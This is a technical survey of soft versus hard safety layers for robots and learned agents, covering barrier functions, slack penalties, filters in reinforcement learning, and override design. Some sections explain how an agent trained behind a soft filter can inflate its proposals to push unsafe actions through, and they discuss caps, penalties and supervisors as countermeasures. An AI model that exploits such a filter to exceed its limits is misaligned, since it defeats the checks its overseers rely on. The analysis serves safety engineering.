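A hard layer has no command to send when no available action satisfies all the constraints. Engineers often add slack for this reason, rather than because they want the constraints to be soft. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) points out that complex robots can have hundreds of constraints, and that these may briefly contradict each other after an unexpected disturbance. Such robots typically need a new command every millisecond. In one of the paper's tests, a widely used solver took more than 90 milliseconds to report that there was no solution.

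The arm in the earlier example has to retreat from an approaching obstacle at 0.3 m/s but can manage only 0.2 m/s. Albustami and colleagues prove that the least slack that makes a single constraint solvable is exactly the shortfall, here 0.1 m/s. With that much slack, the layer can command a retreat at full speed, but the obstacle will still hit the arm if it keeps coming. By the time of contact, the arm would have to match the obstacle's speed of 0.5 m/s, so the shortfall will have grown to 0.3 m/s. It keeps growing after contact, so the bound for limited slack does not help.

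If the penalty weight is too low, the arm won't even retreat as fast as it can. Suppose λ is 3 and the agent proposes moving toward the obstacle at 0.5 m/s. The excess is 0.8 m/s, and the layer lets a quarter of it through, so the arm retreats at only 0.1 m/s and the layer uses twice the necessary slack. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a squared penalty generally leaves some slack at any finite weight whenever the constraint is active, so slack alone does not show that the hard problem was unsolvable. Engineers need to know whether it was. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) makes a related distinction between motors that are too weak to satisfy a constraint and a solver that has failed numerically.

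A linear penalty is better suited to emergencies. If its weight is high enough, the layer gives exactly the hard solution whenever one exists, and uses slack only when the constraints conflict. With one constraint and a g of length 1, "high enough" means ρ > 2d. Morton and colleagues built a solver on this principle, in which each constraint is in one of three states:

- **Inactive:** the action is within the limit.
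- **Active:** the action is at the limit, and the constraint holds.
- **Saturated:** the pressure on the constraint has reached its penalty weight, and the constraint gives way.

To test their solver, the researchers took control problems from a simulated humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom and tightened one constraint until it contradicted the others. Their solver violated one constraint. Two solvers that minimize squared violations violated 28 and 29, because spreading a violation across many constraints makes the sum of squares smaller. Their solver took 54 microseconds on average when it started from the previous solution. They suggest a default weight of about 1,000, although the robot problems they tested often needed no more than 1.

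The weights also determine which constraint gives way. Morton and colleagues describe a robot in a corner with an obstacle moving toward it. If the walls have the higher weight, the robot stays inside them and the obstacle hits it, but if the obstacle has the higher weight, the robot leaves its workspace. A designer who gives every constraint the same weight is also choosing how the robot resolves such conflicts, perhaps without meaning to.

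A layer with such high weights is hard in ordinary use. Other designers use slack to soften a layer that would always have a solution anyway. In *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026), standing still satisfies every constraint while the robots are inside the permitted set, so slack only shapes how they move. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a squared penalty on slack both to keep the problem solvable and to shape the vehicle's motion. Raising the penalty's weight makes the vehicle more cautious, and the framework uses the amount of slack to adjust the balance between performance and safety. Designers can also reduce the need for slack by accounting for the motors' limits when they build the barrier function. In the *V-OCBF* (2025) experiments, a filter that learned its barrier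 function this way used almost no slack.

### Relaxing the approach but not the boundary

A layer can also be soft in the interior of the permitted set and hard at its edge. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) introduced a way of doing this, in which the layer adjusts α instead of adding slack to the limit:

dh/dt ≥ −ωαh

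The layer chooses the factor ω together with the action, with a penalty for moving ω away from its usual value. At the boundary h is zero, so the right-hand side is zero for any ω, and the layer cannot cross the boundary by changing ω.

If the usual value is 1 and the price is p(ω − 1)², the share of an excess that gets through is

(αh)² / ((αh)² + p)

With α = 5 per second and p = 1 (m/s)², the layer lets through 86% of an excess at 50 cm from the boundary, 20% at 10 cm and about 0.2% at 1 cm. This removes much of the over-blocking that a low α causes far from the boundary, and still allows no penetration. A larger ω has the same effect as a larger α, so a layer that acts every T seconds still has to keep ωαT at or below 1.

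This method restores a solution only inside the permitted set. At the boundary, the system still needs an action that moves it inward, so this layer too fails if an obstacle moves faster than the arm. It also doesn't help an operator or agent with a good reason to cross the boundary.

Gessow, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, found that a single factor can block safe actions when a constraint involves several quantities. Their example is a two-link arm that has to avoid poses in which it can't move its tip in some direction. Turning both links together about the shoulder doesn't change the arm's shape, so it brings the arm no closer to such a pose. But the layer with a single factor blocks this motion at the boundary and penalizes it heavily nearby. Gessow and colleagues replaced the factor with a matrix, which can relax each part of the constraint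 separately. They prove that at the boundary their version allows exactly those actions that don't reduce the safety margin. In simulation, the arm also followed its target more closely. An optional extra condition returns the system to the safe region if something pushes it out.

### Softening the goal

When a safety constraint conflicts with a task constraint, the designer can add slack to the task constraint. Xu and colleagues describe a car with adaptive cruise control, which has to approach the speed the driver sets and keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. If the driver sets 30 m/s and a truck ahead is doing 25 m/s, the speed constraint requires the car to approach 30 m/s, while the distance constraint requires it to slow down. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a program may have no solution if both constraints are hard. If the distance constraint stays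 hard and only the speed constraint has slack, the car follows the truck at 25 m/s and speeds up again when the truck leaves the lane.

Softening the goal constraint does not reduce safety, but the system may settle at a point short of its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. If something nudges the system away from such a point, it returns there. A robot stalled in front of a wide obstacle would need a different plan, which a softer goal constraint does not supply. Softening the goal also does not help when the safety constraints contradict each other or require more than the motors can deliver.

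### Getting back to the permitted set

Slack lets a layer choose an action when the system is outside the permitted set, but it does not ensure that the system returns to the set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, studied this problem for predictive safety filters. At every step, such a filter looks for a plan that starts with an action close to the proposal, satisfies the constraints for the next N steps, and ends in a small region known to be safe. If a disturbance pushes the system to a state from which no such plan exists, the filter fails when it is needed.

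The simplest repair has two stages. The filter first finds the plan with the least total slack, ignoring the agent's proposal. It then fixes those slack values and, among the actions they allow, picks the one closest to the proposal. The agent therefore cannot gain extra slack by proposing a more extreme action. Whenever a plan without violations exists, the filter behaves exactly like the hard filter.

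Even so, the system may never get back. Suppose the best plan includes a violation of 0.1 at its fifth step. One step later, the filter can reuse the rest of the plan, with the same violation now at the fourth step. Nothing in the problem forces the total slack to shrink.

Wabersich and Zeilinger fix this by making the constraints slightly stricter for each step further into the future. In one of their examples, the limit tightens by 0.005 per step. When the fifth step becomes the fourth, its limit is looser by 0.005, so the old plan needs only 0.095 of slack. They also put a heavily weighted barrier function on the last state of the plan, in case the plan cannot reach the safe region in time. They prove that with both changes the slack shrinks toward zero and the system returns, provided it starts within a certain larger region and no further disturbance occurs.

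In one of two simulations used to test the filter, a car traveling at about 5 m/s had to stay within 2 m of a center line, and the filter planned 50 steps ahead, each 0.05 seconds long. The car recovered from all the extreme starting points shown. The tightening slightly reduces the system's freedom, because the set to which the system returns is smaller than the hard filter's permitted set.

Solving two optimization problems per step takes time. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) replaces much of the calculation with a network trained to estimate the least total slack from any state. For linear systems, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) avoids planning online. The method starts with a set that some available action can always keep the system inside, and turns that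 set into a barrier function. A single parameter sets how early the filter intervenes. When the system is outside the set, the filter requires progress toward it at every step. On an electric motor drive that needs a command every 150 microseconds, the filter never took longer than about 28 microseconds. The system is guaranteed to return to the set if it starts within a larger set, which the designer has to calculate in advance with some control authority in reserve.

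### A filter trained with a penalty

Learned filters can have the price of a violation built into their training. The filter in *FAITH* is a network that changes the agent's proposed action. A second network, the safety critic, estimates Q, the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes a given action and then does its best to stay safe. Positive values mean a violation. Training adjusts the filter to minimize

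‖change to the action‖² + λ · max(0, Q + margin)

This penalty is linear, although its weight is again written λ. The researchers raise the weight during training, so the filter starts lenient and becomes strict.

When no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action, and the filter trades the size of the change against the predicted harm, so it needs no separate emergency mode. A filter that minimized the formula perfectly would come within D²/λ of the least possible predicted harm, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. For example, if actions range from −1 to 1, a weight of λ = 400 would bring the filter within 0.01.

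The researchers varied the highest weight used in training on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent controlled the acceleration of a point that had to stay between −1 and 1, although the reward was highest at −2 and 2. In the other, the agent drove a car in a circle. The table shows the share of episodes that were safe when the starting state made safety possible and, for the point task, the average worst harm when it did not.

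| Highest weight, relative to the chosen one | Point: safe episodes | Car: safe episodes | Point: unavoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 95.3% | 0.331 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.161 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.150 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.150 |

In the point task, halving the weight barely affected safety, but halving it again removed almost all the protection. A linear penalty would produce a sudden drop like this, since it holds up to a threshold and gives way beyond it. The agent was also learning with the filter in place and earned more reward outside the boundary, so it had an incentive to get past the filter. In the car task, where the conflict may have been weaker, safety fell more gradually. Doubling the weight reduced reward only slightly in either task, which suggests that a designer who is unsure should err toward a higher weight.

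Training with the filter in place also has advantages. When the car's agent trained without the filter and used it only afterward, it earned less than half as much reward, and the share of safe episodes fell to 98.4%.

They then tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, which had to keep every part of its body out of areas that might contain people. When the robot was walking, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 80.4% to 99.95%, and the robot kept 97% of its reward. A hand-designed barrier function for a simplified model of the robot could match that safety, but only with a lower reward.

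In a harder test, the robot was pushed at the start of each episode. Without a filter, 21.5% of episodes were safe, compared with 85.5% with FAITH's learned filter and 84.5% with the best setting of the barrier function. With 4,096 episodes each, the difference between the two filters could easily be chance. FAITH's filter achieved its result by giving up the robot's balance when necessary and letting it fall away from the protected area. In episodes where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion averaged about 15 cm with FAITH and 25 cm without a filter, though it varied a lot between episodes. The researchers also showed a physical robot recovering from a light push and falling away from some boxes after a strong one, but they did not measure how reliably it does this.

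## A person's push and an agent's proposal

A soft fixture yields more the harder the operator pushes, and a soft safety layer yields more the larger the agent's proposed action. This is reasonable for a person, because someone who pushes hard on a boundary usually means to cross it and has a reason. Whether it is reasonable for a learned agent depends on what a large proposed action indicates.

### What a push tells the fixture

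On the admittance-type device from the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.1, a person has to push with 50 N, about the weight of 5 kg, to move the tool sideways at 50 mm per second. Few people would keep that up by accident. An agent's proposal takes no such effort, because it is a set of numbers, and a network can output 5 m/s as easily as 0.5 m/s.

People also mostly push on purpose. Losey and Bajcsy (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people often push a robot during a task because it is doing the task wrong. The robot should then treat the push as evidence of what the person wants, instead of yielding and returning to its old behavior when the person lets go. Because corrections are imprecise, the method is also designed to limit what the robot mistakenly learns from them.

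An agent proposes an action at every step, whether or not anything is wrong with the constraint. A proposal far past the boundary may come from an error, an input unlike the training data, or a reward that leaves out something important. In *FAITH*'s point task, for example, the higher reward outside the boundary was unrelated to whether the boundary was in the right place.

Some conflicts between an agent's proposals and a constraint arise only because the agent is inexperienced. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter adjusted the path curvature that an agent proposed for a drifting car. It corrected the agent heavily early in training and less often later, as the agent's proposals became safer.

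Finally, the person may have information that the fixture's software lacks, as when a surgeon sees that tissue has shifted. An agent can too. If a layer's model leaves out the lid on a cup, a policy that acts on camera images still receives an image of the lid, and could respond to it if it learned to in training. But if the policy and the layer both depend on the same misleading image, a disagreement between them adds little information.

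### Undoing the softness by scaling

Under a squared penalty, the layer executes a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of any excess, so an agent that wants an excess of s only has to propose

d = (1 + λ)s

With a limit of 10 and λ = 3, an agent can get the layer to execute 12 by proposing 18. If the penalty is linear, the agent adds ρ/2 to its intended action, so with ρ = 6 it proposes 15. A barrier function makes inflating the proposal harder but doesn't prevent it. With α = 5 per second and λ = 10, to stay 10 cm past the boundary, the agent has to keep proposing an outward speed of αλ times that depth, or 5 m/s.

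If the layer is present during training and crossing the boundary earns more reward, training makes larger proposals more likely because they earn more. The proposals grow until the executed action earns the most reward. This can happen without the agent planning to defeat the layer or knowing about it.

The repair is a cap. If the software limits the proposed excess to D, then

s ≤ D/(1 + λ)

whatever the agent outputs. To keep the executed excess below 0.05 m/s when D is 1 m/s, the designer needs λ to be at least 19. Under a linear penalty, nothing gets through if ρ is at least 2D. In the barrier example, a cap of 1.5 m/s on the proposed outward speed limits the depth to 3 cm. A human operator comes with a cap already, set by the strength of the arm.

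Many robots have a cap too, because their commands have a fixed range. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-legged robot whose policy controls 12 leg joints, with each command between −1 and 1. If a constraint with a limit of zero depends on only one joint, the largest possible excess is 1. If it depends equally on all 12, with g still of length 1, the largest excess is √12, or about 3.5. The designer therefore has to calculate D along the constraint, not from the range of a single joint.

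A cap limits the damage but does not make the proposals more informative. An agent that gains from crossing may simply propose the maximum every time, for weak reasons and strong ones alike. To get proposals that vary with the reasons for them, the designer can make pushing costly during training by subtracting a penalty for the size of the correction. Suppose each unit of executed excess earns the agent r, and each correction costs w times its square. Under the squared-penalty layer the correction is d − s = λs, so the agent maximizes

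rs − wλ²s²

and the best excess is s = r/(2wλ²). With r = w = 1 and λ = 3, this is about 0.06. The agent now pushes further where crossing is worth more, as a person would. But r comes from the reward that the designer wrote, so if the reward is wrong, the agent will push hard in the wrong places.

### Training behind a filter

Most evidence about how agents respond to safety layers comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward. Engineers can put the safety layer between the agent and the simulator during training, so that the agent observes only the results of the executed actions.

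*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained and used with the same perfect safety filter can perform as well as the best safe agent. A perfect filter prevents every failure and leaves every safe action unchanged. The agent can therefore still do the task in any safe way, and it can't do better than the best of these because the filter only lets safe behavior through.

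The proof requires the filter to separate safe actions from unsafe ones correctly. A filter that blocks some safe actions may block one that the best safe policy needs, and if it lets some unsafe actions through, the agent may learn to use them.

Even a well-placed filter can slow learning down. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyze a problem they call action aliasing, in which a hard projection turns many different proposals into the same executed action. In the earlier example of a gripper near a slanted wall, the layer turned the proposal (0.5, 0) into (0.38, −0.16). It would have done the same with (0.98, 0.64) or (6.38, 7.84), because all three lie on one line pointing straight out from the boundary. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the agent gets no sign of which is closest to being acceptable.

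Many learning algorithms use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for every proposal along a line of aliased proposals, so it can't guide the policy along that line. Markgraf and colleagues showed this with a simulated quadrotor in a single fixed state, where the best action was inside the permitted set. Without a filter, the policy reached that action after 50 updates. With the filter, the policy settled on a proposal outside the permitted set, and the corrected action was still not the best one.

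The flat critic often does less harm in practice than in theory, because a critic that has learned imperfectly is not quite flat. The problem is worse for designs that build the projection into the policy network and calculate the policy's updates through it. Several of Markgraf and colleagues' training runs with that design failed to converge.

The usual remedy is to penalize the agent in proportion to the squared size of the correction, which encourages proposals closer to the boundary. In one set of experiments, penalties helped in most cases, but larger weights could make performance much worse on a pendulum task. On a navigation task whose best route ran close to obstacles, one of the two algorithms did slightly worse with every remedy tested than with none.

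A soft layer would also reduce aliasing. Under a squared penalty, the executed action changes by 1/(1 + λ) for each unit of change in the proposal, so the agent can learn from the difference. This same dependence lets the agent compensate by scaling its proposals. The agent learns to pull its proposals back if the reward is higher inside the boundary, and to push them outward if the reward is higher outside.

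Adding the filter only after training works poorly. Wu and colleagues trained simulated robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and stayed safe in 90.0%. The researchers also added the filter to robots that had been trained without it by four other methods. These robots stayed safe in 84% to 92% of games but won only 41% to 54%. They kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, and the constant corrections made them play worse. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter lowered the win rate for three of the four methods.

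### Leaning on the constraint

An agent that trains behind a filter can come to depend on it, and a person can come to depend on guidance in the same way. In a pilot study for their tube experiment, van Oosterhout and colleagues noticed that several operators moved the tool along a constant line below the guidance path. The operators were resting their arms on the guidance, which carried about half the arm's weight. Their steady push saved effort and was not evidence of where the path should be.

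Researchers test whether an agent depends on its filter by removing the filter after training. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking. They concluded that agents "sometimes" become dependent, and that the random numbers used in training partly determine whether they do. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table shows success rates for agents that trained with a filter. The docking results are for one of the learning algorithms and one of the filters that Hamilton and colleagues tested.

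| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Filter on | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (Yang and colleagues) | No | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | No | 50% | 44% |
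| Docking in three dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the navigation task, an agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded 51.4% of the time, more often than the agent that lost its filter. An agent trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9%, so nearly all of the ability to manage without the filter seems to come from the penalty. In two-dimensional docking, the penalty reduced dependence on the filter but did not remove it. Hamilton and colleagues used a very small penalty there, 0.001 per intervention, and left the effect of its size to later work.

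*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) varied the penalty weight for a simulated drone flying a figure eight. The path went slightly outside the permitted area, so some conflict was unavoidable. With the filter on, the drone scored between 202 and 214 out of a possible 250 at every weight. With the filter removed, it scored 11 and 31 at weights of 0.1 and 1, but 211 and 202 at weights of 10 and 100. A strong penalty had taught the drone to fly without the filter, but it still broke constraints even at the highest weight.

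Dependence on the filter isn't always a fault. Wu and colleagues' robots learned feints and sudden turns earlier than the others. The researchers attribute this to the filter, which braked or steadied the robot whenever it came close to danger. If the filter is accurate and always on, the agent can leave the braking and steadying to it.

Softening the layer after training is risky. If an agent trains behind a hard filter without a penalty, nothing in training keeps its proposals near the boundary, so they may lie far outside it. A layer with λ = 3 would then execute a quarter of that arbitrary excess. These experiments tested only the extreme case, removing the filter, but the results suggest that an agent should train with the layer as soft as it will be in use.

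### When disagreement is evidence

When an agent does its task well and seldom conflicts with its constraints, but keeps proposing to cross one particular boundary, its proposals may still be worth attention. An engineer would check the map if an experienced operator kept pushing against one boundary. Misplaced constraints are not rare. For example, the language model that Brunke and colleagues used produced unneeded rules.

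An agent's objection to a boundary should count for less the more often the agent also objects to correct boundaries. Suppose that 5% of boundaries are misplaced, and that the agent proposes to cross 90% of the misplaced ones and 10% of the correct ones. By Bayes' rule, one objection raises the chance that the boundary is misplaced from 5% to 32%. A second, independent objection raises it to 81%. If the agent relies on its filter and proposes to cross 90% of the correct boundaries too, its objections leave the chance at 5%.

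Persistence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A network that receives nearly the same image 50 milliseconds later will probably make the same mistake again, so the hundredth objection may add almost nothing to the first. Objections from a different camera angle, or from a policy trained separately on other data, would count for more. Repetition also matters in research on human pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that earlier methods treated each correction as an independent event, and examines the connections between them.

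A constant push in one direction is especially hard to interpret. The operators who rested their arms on the guidance held the tool steadily below the path, as they would have if the path had been too high. Van Oosterhout and colleagues could tell the difference because they had drawn the path themselves. If a filter corrects an agent by the same amount every time, an engineer can't tell from the corrections alone whether the agent is relying on the filter or the boundary is wrong.

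An agent could also report how confident it is that an action is safe. This helps if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that actions it rates as 90% likely to be safe turn out to be safe 90% of the time. The estimates need to be calibrated in the cases where the agent and the layer disagree, which good calibration on average doesn't guarantee. Suppose an agent is right about 99% of its actions and disagrees with the layer on 2% of them. If all its mistakes are among the disagreements, it is wrong in half of them. If the layer yields to high reported confidence, training with that layer in place can inflate the confidence just as it can inflate the proposals. The designer would have to train the confidence estimate separately, on whether the actions were safe.

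*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) separates the shield from the learned component. The learned component ranks the possible actions using calibrated estimates, and the system uses uncertainty to decide when to intervene. Each type of robot has its own version of the shield.

Penalties for interventions discourage an agent from objecting to correct boundaries, which makes its remaining objections more informative. But the penalty is the same at a misplaced boundary, so if its weight is high enough, the agent learns to respect that boundary too, and the engineer loses the evidence that it is misplaced.

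### Who holds the override

An ordinary soft layer lets the agent override it with a large enough proposal. For this to be useful, the agent needs information that the layer lacks, and it has to propose crossing correct boundaries less often than misplaced ones. The override also needs a cap, which the software applies after the agent's last calculation so that the agent cannot change it. The cap makes the worst case predictable, but somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

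A designer can instead keep the layer hard and let a human supervisor move the boundary. Wu and colleagues' filter runs 50 times a second, too fast for a person to judge each action, but the supervisor can temporarily open a region or correct the map. By Losey and Bajcsy's argument, the system should remember the correction so that the person does not have to repeat it.

The supervisor also needs a view of the scene that doesn't depend on the layer's own model. The operators in the tube experiment saw the task only from above. In training they could also see it from the side and the rear, and a side view would have shown the vertical error. Smoothing the interaction can also hide errors. In a pilot study, van Oosterhout and colleagues found that adding damping near contact mainly made inaccuracies harder to detect, so they left the damping out.

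The third possibility is a second automatic system. In the designs that Hamilton and colleagues call "simplex", a backup controller takes over when the agent is about to leave the set of states from which the system can stay safe. This controller can only restrict the agent further, and it cannot detect when a boundary is too strict.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a backup policy to decide how much the agent may do. The shield estimates the probability of a later failure if the agent takes its proposed action and the backup policy then takes over. If that probability is below a threshold, the action goes through. The thresholds for all the steps add up to a total risk budget, so a budget of 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. A better backup policy can recover from more situations, so it lets the agent take more actions. However, the backup policy and the shield use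 the same definition of failure, so if that definition is wrong, both will be wrong in the same way.

A second system that can overrule a misplaced constraint therefore needs its own source of information, such as a force sensor, a newer scan or a camera in another position. Suppose the agent wrongly proposes to cross a correct boundary once in 100 encounters, and the second system wrongly approves one in 100 of those proposals. If their errors are independent, a wrong crossing happens once in 10,000 encounters. If both use the same camera and glare causes both errors, a wrong crossing could happen almost once in 100 encounters.

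## Choosing stiffness by place, uncertainty and harm

As long as the map is imperfect, no single stiffness can prevent both over-blocking and escapes. A softer boundary blocks less of the safe ground, but only by using up its margin, the distance a designer keeps between the enforced boundary and the estimated edge of the safe set. A designer can do better by varying the stiffness, if there is information to base the variation on.

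### Softness uses up margin

Suppose a layer's estimate of the safe edge has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The designer puts the boundary 10 mm inside the estimated edge, and the agent always pushes as far as it can. If the boundary is hard, the agent reaches unsafe ground only when the true edge is more than 10 mm (two standard deviations) closer than the estimate, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the boundary yields by 5 mm, only one standard deviation of margin is left, and the probability rises to 15.9%.

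A boundary can easily yield that much. The stiffest passive wall in the earlier haptic example yielded 5 mm under a 10 N push.

The table also gives the over-blocking, measured as the average width of the safe strip that the agent cannot reach.

| Boundary | Map error (standard deviation) | Escapes | Safe ground refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 10 mm margin | 5 mm | 2.3% | 10.0 mm |
| 10 mm margin, yields 5 mm | 5 mm | 15.9% | 5.4 mm |
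| Hard, 5 mm margin | 5 mm | 15.9% | 5.4 mm |
| 15 mm margin, yields 5 mm | 5 mm | 2.3% | 10.0 mm |
| Hard, 5 mm margin | 2.5 mm | 2.3% | 5.0 mm |
| 10 mm margin, yields 5 mm, selective agent | 5 mm | 3.6% | 6.2 mm |

If an agent always pushes against the boundary, one that yields 5 mm gives the same results as a hard one placed 5 mm farther out, so softening the boundary only reduces the margin. Adding 5 mm of margin to compensate restores the old escape rate, but also the old over-blocking.

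A more accurate map helps without this trade-off. Halving the map error halves the margin a hard boundary needs for the same escape rate.

A soft boundary also helps if the agent's push is evidence that the ground is safe. The selective agent in the last row pushes into the extra 5 mm 90% of the time when that ground is safe and 10% of the time when it is not. It escapes 3.6% of the time, but would escape about 12% of the time under a hard boundary that refused the same amount of safe ground.

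Assuming a normal distribution probably makes all these boundaries look better than they are. Some map errors are far larger than the usual scatter, as when the cameras miss an object altogether. If they miss a laptop, the map has no boundary around it, so adding a centimeter of margin doesn't protect it.

### Setting stiffness from a camera image

One way to choose stiffness is from the scene itself. *Stiffness Copilot*, which researchers at Meta published in March 2026, uses a camera on a robot's wrist to decide how stiff the arm should be in each direction. The operator controls where the robot's hand goes, and a neural network sets the stiffness 90 times a second.

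To train the network, one of the researchers did each task 16 times in simulation, where the software could record every contact force. For each stage of a task, such as a door open at 30 degrees, the software found the directions in which the surroundings pushed back hardest. It then set the robot's stiffness low in those directions and high in the others. The network learned to predict these stiffness values from images. When the robot opens a cabinet door, it is stiff along the arc of the door and soft across it, so a small steering error doesn't wrench the hinge.

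The researchers compared this with a constantly soft arm (300 N/m) and a constantly stiff one (3,000 N/m). The network could choose any stiffness in between. Eighteen people used all three settings, in varying order, to wipe a marker line off a vase, insert a gear-shaped pin into a hole with 0.3 mm of clearance, and open a cabinet door. They controlled the arm with tracked hand movements and felt no forces. Each person had three attempts at each task with each setting. An attempt failed if it took more than 60 seconds or set off the emergency stop.

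| Task | Measure | Soft arm | Variable | Stiff arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping | Peak force | 61 N | 59 N | 117 N |
| | Success | 76% | 87% | 24% |
| | Time | 31 s | 25 s | 34 s |
| Pin insertion | Peak force | 49 N | 33 N | 81 N |
| | Success | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| | Time | 35 s | 24 s | 22 s |
| Door | Peak force | 41 N | 64 N | 101 N |
| | Success | 83% | 70% | 31% |
| | Time | 25 s | 15 s | 19 s |

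In every task, people pressed less hard with variable stiffness than with the stiff arm, and in two of the three they were significantly faster than with the soft arm. They rated their workload at 39 out of 100 with variable stiffness, compared with 49 for the soft arm and 52 for the stiff one. In wiping, the variable setting had the best average on all three measures. In the door task, people pressed more lightly and succeeded more often with the soft arm than with the variable setting, but took ten seconds longer.

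These results don't show how much of the benefit came from varying the stiffness. The study didn't test a constant medium stiffness, such as 1,000 N/m, which might have done nearly as well. The arm's resistance to twisting also differed between conditions, with a fixed medium value in the variable condition and a low and a high value in the other two. The times include only successful attempts, and the wiping comparison is based on nine people. The network was trained on the same three tasks, so its performance with an unfamiliar door is unknown.

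*Stiffness Copilot* varies the stiffness of the arm, while a safety layer would have to vary the stiffness of a boundary. The layer could use the same kind of information, for instance to make the boundary stiff around a glass and soft around a cushion. It would then depend on the camera to tell the two objects apart.

### Stiffness from the spread of demonstrations

Mühlbauer, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures*, instead set the stiffness from operators' repeated demonstrations of a movement. The guidance fixture is stiff where the demonstrations agree and leaves the operator more freedom where they differ.

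Mühlbauer and colleagues calculate the fixture's stiffness from the precision of the demonstrations, which is one divided by their variance. They set two precision thresholds. The fixture has no stiffness below the lower threshold and full stiffness above the upper one, and in between the stiffness rises in proportion. They don't just multiply the precision by a constant, because nearly identical demonstrations would then produce a stiffness too high for the robot to stay stable.

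They used this to guide people in picking up a bottle, with a full stiffness of 300 N/m. Their thresholds give the full stiffness to any direction in which the demonstrations had a standard deviation below about 4.5 cm. The stiffness drops to about 130 N/m at 6 cm and is zero at 10 cm or more. Because the three demonstrations had approached the bottle from different angles, the fixture let the operator move around the bottle almost freely while keeping the gripper pointed at it.

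When several fixtures act at once, the same framework gives more weight to those with less uncertainty. Six expert users moved the bottle into a crate with this weighting and with equal weights. The forces averaged 6.2 N with the uncertainty weighting and 10.8 N with equal weights. Users placed the bottle successfully in 21 of 24 trials with the uncertainty weighting and 17 of 24 with equal weights, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

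In another test, the users moved a chess piece across a board. This took 7.7 seconds with a camera-based fixture of variable stiffness and 11.5 seconds with guidance toward only the two end squares. However, none of these trials compared variable stiffness with a well-chosen fixed value.

The spread of demonstrations is also ambiguous. People may vary their movements because the exact path doesn't matter, or because the movement is difficult and they keep getting it slightly wrong. In the second case the operator needs more guidance, but the fixture will provide less.

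### When the layer is unsure

Mühlbauer and colleagues argue that guidance should be weaker where uncertainty is higher, including where there are no demonstrations. This makes sense for guidance, because a fixture without a good estimate of the path has no good direction to pull in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies a similar rule to a safety layer.

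Their layer protects a simulated four-legged robot from falling. Five networks each estimate the probability that the robot will stay up over the next few steps, and the layer bases its constraint on the more pessimistic estimates. The standard deviation of the five, σ, measures how much they disagree. If the agent's action would violate the constraint, the layer corrects it but allows some slack, and the slack gets cheaper as σ grows. The share of the excess that the layer lets through is

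σ² / (σ² + λ‖g‖²)

where λ is the penalty weight and g again measures how strongly the action affects the constraint. This is the squared penalty from before, with λ/σ² in place of λ.

With the weight that Ju and colleagues chose, λ = 1,000, the layer is almost hard most of the time. The estimates are probabilities, so σ can hardly exceed 0.5, and if g has length 1, the layer lets through at most 0.025% of the excess. If the action has little influence and g has length 0.01, the layer lets through 9% at σ = 0.1 and 47% at σ = 0.3. The rule therefore matters mainly when a strict correction would be very large. Disagreement also has an opposite effect, because it lowers the pessimistic estimate and makes the layer intervene sooner.

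One of their recordings shows why a designer might want a layer to yield when its estimate is uncertain. It comes from a version that predicts the robot's next state with a standard simulator model. On uneven ground with strong disturbances, this version's estimate fell to about 0.5, while the state the robot actually reached rated close to 1. The networks' disagreement rose sharply at the same moments, and the layer changed the agent's actions unnecessarily. A correction based on such an estimate may even point in the wrong direction.

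The complete method kept the robot up more often than an agent without a safety layer or one with a learned barrier function. Ju and colleagues compared complete methods and different prediction horizons, so their results do not show whether the slack rule contributed.

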